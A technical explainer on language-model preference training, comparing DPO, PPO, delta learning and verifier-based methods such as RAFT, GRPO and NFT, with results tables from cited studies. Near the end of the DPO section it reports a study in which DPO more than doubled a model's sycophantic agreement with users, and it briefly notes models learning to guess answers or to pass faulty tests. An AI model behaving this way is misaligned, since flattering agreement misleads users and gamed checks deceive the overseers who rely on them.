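They then tried the idea at a realistic scale. Tülu 3 is a family of open models whose preference data came from models with up to 72 billion parameters, with GPT-4o as the judge. The judging alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the same prompts and the same eight-billion-parameter SFT model, but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from an even smaller one. Nobody judged the individual responses. They then trained with DPO and averaged the scores on 11 benchmarks:

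| Source of chosen responses | Source of rejected responses | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3.2, 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

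In the second row, the model that wrote the chosen responses scored 11.4 points below the Tülu model, yet training the Tülu model to prefer those responses to even worse ones still raised its score by 2.1 points. The last two rows show that easily produced pairs worked as well as the original data.

SFT, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the one being trained. Even SFT on responses from a 72-billion-parameter model produced smaller gains than DPO with chosen responses from the three-billion-parameter one. Geng and colleagues caution that the Tülu model had already gone through SFT on strong responses, so further training of the same kind may have added little.

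A simple model of classification shows why the difference between two responses can be more useful than either one. In this model, each classifier is a direction, and its quality is how closely it points towards the correct direction. Suppose a student has an alignment of 0.8 and two teachers have 0.3 and 0.1. Imitating the better teacher would pull the student down towards 0.3. Moving towards the better teacher and away from the worse one adds a step whose component in the correct direction is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The step also includes the teachers' errors, but with many dimensions these are mostly unrelated to the student's errors. Geng and colleagues prove that under such conditions the student usually improves, provided training stops before the errors build up.

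A difference in quality between the preferred and rejected responses doesn't always help. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. But the Tülu model got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model. Both the preferred and rejected responses became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this did damage because even the rejected responses were much better than the Tülu model's own, so the negative gradient was suppressing good behaviour.

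Delta learning strongly supports the second explanation, because its chosen responses give a likelihood-only method little or nothing worth imitating. It is weaker evidence about pairs with excellent chosen responses, where imitation can produce much of the improvement.

### Does stale data matter?

DPO and preferred-only fine-tuning usually train on the same fixed set of preference pairs, so stale data cannot explain why DPO does better. Stale data more plausibly explains why one round of best-of-n distillation does worse than repeated rounds or PPO.

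Tajwar and colleagues tested staleness by changing how many responses the model generated before its next update. With larger batches, more of the samples came from an outdated version of the model by the time they were used for training. On AlpacaFarm, small batches led to higher rewards for both RWR and REINFORCE. They also helped in the bandit problems, especially when the reward peaked at the unlikely token, but made little difference in Mode Length.

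Some reuse of samples was harmless or even helpful. In Min Length, best-of-n distillation did better with two gradient steps per sample than with one, though many more steps hurt it. PPO did about as well with eight steps as with one, probably because its clipping limits how much old samples can change the model. SFT on old winners has no such limit and keeps pulling the model back towards the version that generated them.

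In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues analyse the same issue in terms of coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible responses the training data includes. Fresh samples can add kinds of responses that the original data missed, but only those the current model can write. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM Alignment?* reports that on-policy data was three times as effective as static data for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. It attributes the difference to models benefiting from diverse data early in preference training and from high-quality data later. Early on, a model may learn more from other models' responses than from its own.

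### PPO had the bigger optimization problem

If poor optimization had held back the simple methods, they should have fallen short of their own targets while PPO came closer to its target. Zhang and Ranganath found the opposite. They ran PPO with four values of β, three versions of the objective and three sources of preference judgments on each of two datasets, which makes 72 settings. These are the win rates over the starting model for the standard objective, with preferences either from a learned reward model or from the judge model that also scored the results:

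| Dataset and source of preferences | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, learned reward model | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 58.5% |
| OpenAssistant, perfect judge | 49.6% | 44.3% | 53.7% | 46.2% |
| Anthropic dialogue, learned reward model | 70.5% | 63.9% | 69.4% | 54.6% |
| Anthropic dialogue, perfect judge | 42.0% | 55.1% | 50.3% | 48.6% |

The results show no pattern of higher win rates with a smaller β, or with a perfect judge instead of a learned reward model, although theory predicts both. The highest win rate across the 72 settings was 70.5%, not far above the two-thirds that preferred-only fine-tuning could reach with perfect labels. In 19 settings, the trained model lost to its starting point more often than it won.

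Noise in the reward may explain the poor results with a perfect judge. The judge compared each new response with one random response from the original model, so the reward depended partly on the quality of that random response. The learned reward model scored each response by itself, which removes this noise.

Across all the settings, how well a run minimized its own loss predicted its win rate better than β, the version of the objective, or the source of preferences did. This suggests the details of optimization mattered more than the theoretical quality of the target. DPO showed a milder version of the same problem. Its win rate matched the prediction when β was large, but fell short when β was small and the target was further away.

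These runs used one PPO implementation on one 2.8-billion-parameter model, and better tuning might have recovered some of the loss. Even so, they make it harder to claim that likelihood-only methods lost because PPO had the better objective. Tajwar and colleagues' results also suggest that PPO leaves room for improvement, since DPO on fresh samples produced shorter responses than PPO in both Min Length and Skew Length.

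### When good responses are already likely

The simple methods did nearly as well as the others when the reference model already gave good responses often. In Mode Length, all the methods performed about equally. In the bandit problem, RWR came closer to IPO with the reward peak at token 20 than at token 70. When Tajwar and colleagues tried a version with one-token responses, best-of-n distillation beat IPO if the peak was in the likely region.

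The doubling limit helps explain this. If labels are perfect and a fraction g of the reference model's responses are good, preferred-only fine-tuning raises that fraction to 1 − (1 − g)²:

| Good responses before training | Good responses after training |
|---|---|
| 70% | 91% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 1% | 2% |

A more complicated method has little left to gain at 70%, but at 1% the model remains bad at the task, so a method that can change the model more has a large advantage.

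General instruction-following is often closer to the second case. Tajwar and colleagues cite evidence that people usually prefer responses much longer than those the reference model tends to write. In AlpacaFarm, PPO lengthened the SFT model's responses far more than preferred-only training did. Some of this preference for length may be judge bias, but either way, a method that stays close to the reference model will score poorly on such a test.

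## Why did the field adopt direct preference losses?

When good responses are rare, training has to move the model far from where it started, and until 2023 the usual method was reinforcement learning. DPO can also move the model that far, using a fixed set of preference pairs and a loss that is almost as easy to run as SFT. Even so, the first notable model trained with DPO came more than four months after the paper, and in later tests DPO has mostly performed slightly worse than well-tuned PPO.

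### From the known optimum to a loss

DPO starts from the same KL-penalized objective as PPO, whose optimum is

target(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), so Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log [target(y | x) / reference(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the β × log Z(x) terms cancel:

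P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β × log [target(y₁ | x) / reference(y₁ | x)] − β × log [target(y₂ | x) / reference(y₂ | x)])

The last step is to put the model being trained in place of the target and make the observed labels as probable as possible:

loss = −log σ(β × log [model(chosen | x) / reference(chosen | x)] − β × log [model(rejected | x) / reference(rejected | x)])

This is the ordinary reward-model loss, except that β times a log-ratio of probabilities, called the implicit reward, replaces the reward model's score. Writing rewards this way loses nothing important, because two rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every family of such equivalent rewards contains one that a language model can express in this form.

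The cancellation may also remove a source of instability, because DPO doesn't need a baseline for the reward. In Rafailov and colleagues' analysis, log Z(x) serves as this baseline. Gradients in reinforcement learning can be very noisy without one, and the value model that PPO trains to supply it can be hard to optimize.

In the running example, the reference model gives G and B equal probability, so the difference in implicit reward is β × log [P(G) / P(B)]. The labeller prefers G 73.1% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. The loss is therefore lowest when G is e^(1/β) times as likely as B. At β = 0.25, the odds are 54.6 to 1, so G has a probability of 98.2%.

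### What one update does

Write r̂ for the implicit reward. For one pair, a training step moves the model's weights in the direction

β × w × [∇ log model(chosen | x) − ∇ log model(rejected | x)], where w = σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen))

The bracket raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor w depends on how wrongly the model orders the pair. It is 0.5 at the start, when the model equals the reference model and both implicit rewards are zero. If the chosen response's implicit reward is 4 points higher than the rejected one's, w falls to 0.018, and if it is 4 points lower, w rises to 0.982. The unlikelihood baseline in the DPO paper lacked this factor and produced gibberish, and Rafailov and colleagues believe the missing factor was the cause.

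In the running example, training stops at a finite gap between G and B because the labels disagree. Pairs with two copies of the same response have no effect, because the two halves of the bracket cancel. G is the chosen response in 73.1% of the mixed pairs, and every pair has the same weight at first, so the model is pulled towards G. When G leads by 1 point, pairs where G was chosen have a weight of 0.269 and pairs where B was chosen have a weight of 0.731. The pulls towards G and B are then equal, since 73.1% × 0.269 = 26.9% × 0.731.

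A small β delays this slowdown. At β = 0.1, the chosen response leads by 1 point once its likelihood relative to the rejected one has grown about 22,000-fold. For two 200-token responses, this is a relative change of only 0.05 nats per token.

### What DPO adds to the earlier methods

Preferred-only fine-tuning and pairwise quality tokens have one fixed target. DPO lets the developer choose how far to go:

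| Training, with unlimited data | Share of G | Win rate over the reference model | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred-only, or a "good" token | 61.6% | 52.7% | 0.03 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 73.1% | 55.3% | 0.11 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 88.1% | 58.8% | 0.33 |
| DPO, β = 0.25 | 98.2% | 61.1% | 0.60 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | over 99.99% | 61.6% | 0.69 |

The difference is larger when the good answer is rare. Suppose the reference model gives an excellent answer once in a thousand attempts, and that answer's reward is 1 point higher than any other's. Preferred-only fine-tuning can raise its probability to at most 0.2%, while DPO's target at β = 0.1 is 95.7%.

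Reward-weighted regression has the same target as DPO, but at a low β it puts nearly all the weight on a few responses. DPO weights every pair equally at the start of training, whatever β is, so it uses every comparison.

Preferred-only fine-tuning remained useful after DPO. The responses in public preference datasets often come from a model that others can't obtain, so they can't use it as DPO's reference model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend training a substitute by SFT on the chosen responses and then running DPO from that model.

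### How it spread

The DPO paper appeared on May 29, 2023. Lambert attributes the delay that followed to the need to work out which data and settings to use, and in particular to find that DPO needs surprisingly low learning rates, which set the size of each training step.

*Zephyr* ended the delay in October 2023. Its developers used a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, a fortieth of the 2 × 10⁻⁵ they used for SFT. Training took two to four hours on 16 processors. *Zephyr* reports that the seven-billion-parameter model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Meta's Llama 2 chat model. The Llama model had ten times as many parameters and had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developers acknowledged that GPT-4, which marked the answers, might favour long responses and models trained on its own output. Zephyr was much weaker than the leading commercial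 models at mathematics and coding.

A month later, the Allen Institute for AI's *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that the recipe worked at a larger scale by applying Zephyr's settings to Tülu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The team chose DPO because it was simple to implement, and described the largest run as the first stable use of DPO at that size. The 70-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 86.6% to 95.1%. But its score on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, fell from 53.6 to 35.8, and its average over seven benchmarks fell from 73.8 to 72.1.

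Meta adopted DPO for Llama 3 in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that DPO took less compute than PPO and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Meta ran DPO in several rounds and trained mainly on preference data from the latest rounds, so the responses came from models similar to the one being trained. Developers also used DPO or a variant to train NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, Tülu 3 and, in 2025, Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3.

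### Separating the causes

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) attributes DPO's rapid rise to "theoretical elegance and computational efficiency". The elegance probably helped attract researchers, but it can't be the main reason developers used the method. The derivation was complete in May 2023, yet no notable model came out of it that summer, and reward-weighted regression has the same target but never became popular.

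People chose DPO over PPO because it takes less memory and time. By the memory figures given earlier, DPO needs 20 bytes per parameter, half as much as PPO. Lambert points out that the pairs don't change during training, so a developer can compute the reference model's probabilities once, store them and unload the reference model. The time savings are larger. For a 13-billion-parameter model, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports nine hours for DPO, against three days for PPO plus about ten hours to train its reward model. Generating text took up more than 95% of PPO's training time.

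People chose DPO over preferred-only fine-tuning because it scored better, even though preferred-only fine-tuning takes even less compute. On the same UltraFeedback data, preferred-only fine-tuning made Zephyr worse, while DPO improved it.

Ready-made code made DPO even easier to adopt. The loss takes four lines of Python, and the rest is ordinary language-model training. Zephyr's developers published their training code and data. In *Life after DPO*, Lambert (2024) predicted that DPO would produce more models than any other method because it was extremely simple to implement and worked well with existing software for training on many processors.

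The data may have mattered more than any of this. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* tested DPO on 14 preference datasets, starting from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, which averaged 56.8 across six benchmark categories. After DPO, the average ranged from 51.5 with one set of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare models, to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. AlpacaFarm's human preferences gave 56.2, slightly below the starting point. UltraFeedback came out in October 2023, the same month as Zephyr. Before then, someone could have run DPO correctly on public data and seen little improvement.

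The new dataset and the low learning rate arrived together, so we can't tell from the timing which one ended the delay. Direct evidence shows that the learning rate matters, but the best value depends on the model. The Tülu developers tried rates of 5 × 10⁻⁸, 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ and settled on Zephyr's 5 × 10⁻⁷. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that 2 × 10⁻⁶ worked best of five rates, and Meta used 10⁻⁵ for Llama 3, 20 times Zephyr's rate.

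### Both probabilities can fall

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. If training lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 10 nats and the rejected one's by 30, the loss at β = 0.1 is 0.13. It would be the same if the chosen response's had risen by 10 nats and the rejected one's had fallen by 10. In the first case both responses have become less likely, and the loss doesn't control which other responses gain that probability.

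*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives an example with three responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 50% each and never gives the third. The data consists of one comparison, in which the first response beat the second. If the trained model gives the first two responses probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which is zero when b is zero, for any positive a. A model that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore has a loss of zero. PPO could never reach this model, because the KL penalty for a response that the reference model never gives is infinite.

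The derivation that gives DPO and PPO the same optimum assumes that the comparisons cover every response the model might give. Xu and colleagues prove that with limited data, every solution PPO can find also minimizes DPO's loss, but DPO's loss has other minima that PPO cannot find. The theorem doesn't show how often DPO reaches those minima. In a small test with eight prompts and eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that response was missing from the data. PPO's reward model also overrated some of the missing responses, but the KL penalty limited the effect on the policy.

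Defenders of DPO can argue that a fall in the chosen response's probability isn't necessarily harmful, since a better model may give more probability to answers that aren't in the dataset. Lambert writes that the practical effect is not well known, though it may be one reason why methods that use fresh samples do better. To limit the fall, developers can add an SFT term on the chosen response, as ORPO does, or use variants that adjust the loss, such as Cal-DPO and AlphaPO.

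### Implicit rewards can grow without limit

In the running example, contradictory labels stopped the gap from growing. Most long responses in real datasets appear only once, so such contradictions are rare and a wider gap always lowers the loss. β then affects how quickly the gap grows but no longer determines how large it eventually gets.

A reward model trained on the same pairs has the same problem. But PPO training freezes the reward model before changing the language model, and the KL penalty then applies to whatever scores the reward model gives. DPO has no second stage with a separate penalty. In practice, the gap stays limited because training stops early and takes small steps, which may partly explain why low learning rates matter so much. IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared-error loss, penalizes a gap that is too wide as well as one that is too narrow.

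Overfitting seems less harmful in practice than in theory. After one pass of DPO over the data, Zephyr ordered the training pairs perfectly, a clear sign of overfitting, yet the version with the best MT-Bench score was trained for three passes. But longer DPO training did hurt a model that had already had more than one pass of SFT.

### Fixed data limits what DPO can learn

Unlike PPO, standard DPO draws no new samples during training. As early as September 2023, Liu and colleagues, who worked on the follow-up to SLiC-HF, criticized the DPO paper for using preference data from other models without studying the effect of the samples' source.

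Xu and colleagues tested this on SafeRLHF, a dataset in which each response has labels for safety and helpfulness. They wanted a model that put safety first. Their starting point was Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset whose responses look quite different from SafeRLHF's:

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
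| Then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Then PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| SFT on Alpaca and on safe responses, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Four rounds of DPO on new samples | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| SFT on Alpaca and on safe responses, then PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Bringing the reference model closer to the data helped DPO, and so did removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe. The largest gain in safety came from iterative DPO. In each round, the model writes new responses, a learned reward model labels them, DPO trains on the new pairs, and the result becomes the next round's reference model. Iterative DPO matched PPO's safety but not its helpfulness, and it required the reward model and text generation that DPO was supposed to avoid.

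### DPO against PPO

Xu and colleagues noticed that DPO topped academic benchmarks while the most successful products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, used PPO. They suspected that academic groups were running PPO badly. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with GPT-4 as the judge, their PPO model won 42% of comparisons against DPO and lost 30%, with 28% ties. Against iterative DPO, it won 36% and lost 28%.

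Their largest differences came from competitive programming, where test cases replace human judgment. These are the results for the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama:

| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | – | – | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

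On APPS, a problem counts as solved if one of five programs passes. On CodeContests, the model writes 1,000 programs, checks them against the public tests, and submits ten. The DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code, so its 0.0% reflects a failed training run and is weak evidence of the normal gap between the methods. It was trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, which it hadn't written itself. The results for iterative DPO are more worrying because it did worse than SFT even though the labels were nearly perfect and the model had written many of the programs.

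PPO needed careful tuning to get these scores. With batches of 64 and none of Xu and colleagues' improvements, PPO lowered the introductory APPS score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages within each batch raised the score to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model during training raised it to 44.4%. Even the tuned version scored slightly below SFT on the seven-billion-parameter model. A team without the time to find these settings could reasonably have concluded that PPO didn't work.

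*Unpacking DPO and PPO* gives a better idea of the gap in general use. It trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with both methods on the same labelled pairs and averaged the results over the same six categories:

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

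PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. Training DPO on the best of these datasets instead of the worst raised its score by 6.3 points. PPO's advantage was largest in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), while DPO was 2.5 points better on truthfulness. Using a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised PPO's average on UltraFeedback from 62.2 to 62.8.

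PPO's small lead also depended on fresh samples. When the developers generated eight times as many responses between updates, training took 12 hours instead of 60, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost level with DPO. Speeding up PPO this way may therefore remove most of the reason to choose it.

Meta's preference for DPO in Llama 3 doesn't fit this pattern, but Meta compared the methods at a much larger scale, where PPO's compute requirements are harder to meet. Meta also kept collecting new preference data, which reduces DPO's main disadvantage.

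### Online variants and DPO's place today

Online DPO goes further than repeated rounds by sampling responses from the current model and labelling them throughout training. Discriminator-Guided DPO (D2PO) labels them with a reward model. These methods still avoid PPO's value model, and in Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, direct losses on fresh samples did at least as well as PPO. But sampling and labelling during training add back much of the computation that DPO avoided.

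Many open models were trained on preference data that mixed their own responses with those of other models, as Tülu 3 was in 2024. In 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 independently went back to using only other models' responses for many of their pairs. They applied delta learning, taking the chosen responses from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and the rejected ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter version.

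Some newer pipelines add a step after DPO. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 use SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for example by running code or comparing a number with the solution. RLVR doesn't need a model of human preferences, but it works only on tasks where a program can check the answer. Stronger models can also supply training text before SFT. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes collecting worked reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and adding the examples with correct answers at that stage. After SFT, the pipeline uses DPO for improvements that further SFT doesn't provide.

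The choice of DPO is therefore only partly settled. When a model has to learn from ordinary preference pairs, comparing chosen and rejected responses almost certainly beats training on the chosen ones alone. Lambert thinks the choice of direct preference loss matters much less than the data and the starting model. Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with DPO or a similar loss, but also judges these methods "a hair behind" reinforcement learning. Reasoning models have led laboratories to invest in better software for reinforcement learning, and Lambert expects this investment to make reinforcement learning's advantage permanent.

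*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) raised a new concern about DPO's side effects. In the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of agreeing with users when it shouldn't more than doubled during the DPO stage and stayed high through RLVR. The DPO data included 125,000 pairs built by delta learning and another 125,000 whose responses a GPT model had judged. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone led to more sycophancy than training on the judged pairs alone. A likely explanation is that the larger Qwen model differs from the smaller one in more than quality, and DPO can teach any consistent difference between them, even through pairs unrelated to agreeing with the user.

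## When is training on selected outputs enough?

Selecting outputs works much better when a program can check them. In mathematics, for example, a program can compare a final answer with the known solution, so a developer can train on correct answers instead of responses that merely won a comparison. With fresh samples in every round, this method comes close to the reinforcement learning used for reasoning models. It falls behind when the samples are old, when few attempts succeed, or when training continues after the model's answers have become too similar.

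### RAFT against GRPO and PPO

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), Xiong, Yao and colleagues trained two models on about 860,000 mathematics problems with known answers. In each iteration, the model wrote four responses to each of 1,024 problems, and a program checked the final answers. RAFT then trained the model only on the correct responses.

GRPO also learns from the wrong ones. It takes each response's reward, subtracts the average for that problem and divides by the standard deviation. If one response in four is correct, its advantage is +1.73 and each wrong response gets −0.58. Xiong and colleagues also tested RAFT++, which still trains only on correct responses but adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping. These are the average scores on three mathematics benchmarks:

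| Method | Learns from wrong answers? | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | no | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | yes | 48.8% | – |
| REINFORCE | yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ achieved 99% of GRPO's gain with the Qwen model and 95% with the Llama model. Plain RAFT roughly matched PPO on Qwen. Xiong and colleagues tuned the settings of every algorithm, so poorly tuned baselines probably don't explain the close scores.

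RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed at around iteration 100 and GRPO overtook it. By then, RAFT++'s entropy (how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) had fallen much further than GRPO's. When a model's entropy is low, its four attempts at each problem are similar. The model learns little if all four are right, and RAFT++ has nothing to train on if all four are wrong. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, kept the Llama model's entropy steadier and improved RAFT++ late in training.

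Training on wrong answers did not always help. When all four responses to a problem are wrong, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, but plain REINFORCE makes all four less likely without making a correct one more likely. Dropping these problems improved REINFORCE more than any other single change, while dividing rewards by their standard deviation made little difference. Much of GRPO's lead over REINFORCE therefore came from ignoring problems with no correct responses, which RAFT also does.

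### Training only on wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split reinforcement learning into its two halves. One version raised the probability of correct responses and ignored wrong ones, while the other lowered the probability of wrong responses and ignored correct ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on 7,500 problems and measured how many test problems it solved at least once in a given number of attempts:

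| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct responses only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with correct responses at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

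Training on correct responses helped when the model had a single attempt, but on MATH the trained model did worse than the untrained one when given four or more attempts. Training on wrong responses gave nearly the same gain at one attempt and did no worse than the untrained model at 256 attempts. AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of 3.3 points is one problem.

A model can learn to solve problems without training on any correct solutions, by making its wrong answers less likely. The probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other. Averaged over everything the current model might write, updates that make correct answers more likely are identical to updates that make wrong answers less likely. They differ in practice because training uses a few samples at a time and often takes several steps on each batch.

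For example, suppose a problem has two correct solutions, A with a probability of 30% and B with 20%, and the model is wrong the other 50% of the time. Training draws one response and takes a step of size 1. If it uses only correct responses, B's raw score rises by 0.8 when the model writes B and falls by 0.2 when it writes A. If it uses only wrong responses, B's score rises by 0.2 whenever the model makes a mistake. Either way, B's score rises by 0.10 on average. But with only correct responses, a run of As makes B rarer, which makes further As more likely, and the model can end up using only one solution. Penalizing mistakes raises the scores of both A and B, and the updates stop when the model no longer makes mistakes.

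The same argument explains why RAFT came so close to GRPO. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that RAFT can be seen as REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0. With fresh samples, RAFT's average update on each problem therefore points in the same direction as GRPO's, even though RAFT never trains on wrong answers.

Training on wrong answers alone is less reliable than Zhu and colleagues' scores suggest. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models, using DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, to train on both correct and wrong responses. On Qwen2.5-Math 7B, training on either kind alone helped, but less than training on both. Training on either kind alone harmed a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's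 output. On Qwen3-8B-Base, training on only correct responses taught the model to guess answers without working them out, and training on only wrong ones eventually produced garbled text. Lowering the probability of wrong answers doesn't control which other outputs become more likely, and the unlikelihood baseline in the DPO paper had the same weakness.

### Where training on correct answers falls short

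Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, found a way to learn from mistakes with a supervised loss. Let g be the share of the old model's answers to a question that are correct. The old model is then a mixture of two distributions:

old model = g × (its correct answers) + (1 − g) × (its wrong answers)

Rearranging this gives the distribution of wrong answers:

wrong answers = (old model − g × correct answers) / (1 − g)

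Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT) replaces "correct answers" in the second formula with the model being trained. It fits the model to the correct responses and the formula to the wrong ones. The formula gives a wrong response more probability only if the model gives it less, so the likelihood loss lowers the model's probability of wrong responses. Chen and colleagues prove that with fresh samples and suitable weights on the questions, NFT's gradient equals GRPO's.

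They compared it with training on correct responses alone, drawing new samples throughout. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Qwen2.5, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 29.6% |
| Correct responses only | 48.3% | 52.8% |
| GRPO | 49.5% | – |
| DAPO | 51.2% | 59.9% |
| NFT | 51.7% | 59.2% |

Training on correct responses alone produced 83% of NFT's gain at 7 billion parameters and 78% at 32 billion. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on mistakes matters more for larger models. Two models are weak evidence for that, especially since only the smaller one was specialized for mathematics.

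*Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026) compares RAFT with GRPO for training small models on 1,800 school mathematics problems. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RAFT raised accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of such problems, from 61.1% to 67.0%, and GRPO raised it to 71.0%. With a half-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised accuracy from 41.5% to 50.9%, but RAFT cut it to 14.1%. One cause may be that this version of RAFT kept the highest-scoring response to every problem, even when all eight responses were wrong. Keeping only correct responses, as Xiong and colleagues did, avoids this.

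Training on selected outputs also did much worse than GRPO when all the outputs came from the starting model. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same 100 counting problems, with 19,200 responses for each method. For fine-tuning, all the responses were sampled from the starting model, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3, and only the correct ones were used for training. For GRPO, they were sampled from the model as it improved over 300 steps. On problems of mixed difficulty, fine-tuning raised test accuracy from 67.3% to 69.6%, while GRPO raised it to 78.8%. The fine-tuning runs included a search over nine settings for each set of problems, while GRPO had no such search.

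In another comparison, on 73 problems the starting model sometimes solved, GRPO led by 10.9 points. Three rounds of fine-tuning with new samples closed about 30% of that gap. Chaudhry did not test fine-tuning with new samples at every step, so the result doesn't contradict Xiong and colleagues, whose RAFT resampled in every iteration and had thousands of times as many problems. Chaudhry also tested only one artificial task and one small model.

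Most of GRPO's gain came on hard problems, and the mix of training data helps explain why fine-tuning missed it. Of the 100 problems in the mixed set, 34 were hard, but they accounted for only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses (7.5%). Chaudhry suggests limiting the number of responses per problem but did not test this.

### Why the verdict differs from human preferences

If a reliable checker passes G and always fails B in the running example, the target distribution for one round of selection is 100% G, compared with 61.6% G when a person compares pairs.

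Checkers make mistakes too. Suppose 30% of a model's programs are correct, and the tests pass all of these and a tenth of the faulty ones. Then 37% pass, but only 81% of those are correct, so a model trained on them would learn to write some faulty programs. A failed test still reliably shows that a program is faulty. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes an algorithm for this situation, which lowers the probability of responses that fail and treats those that pass as unlabelled. The penalty on a failed response weakens once the response has become much less likely than under the reference model.

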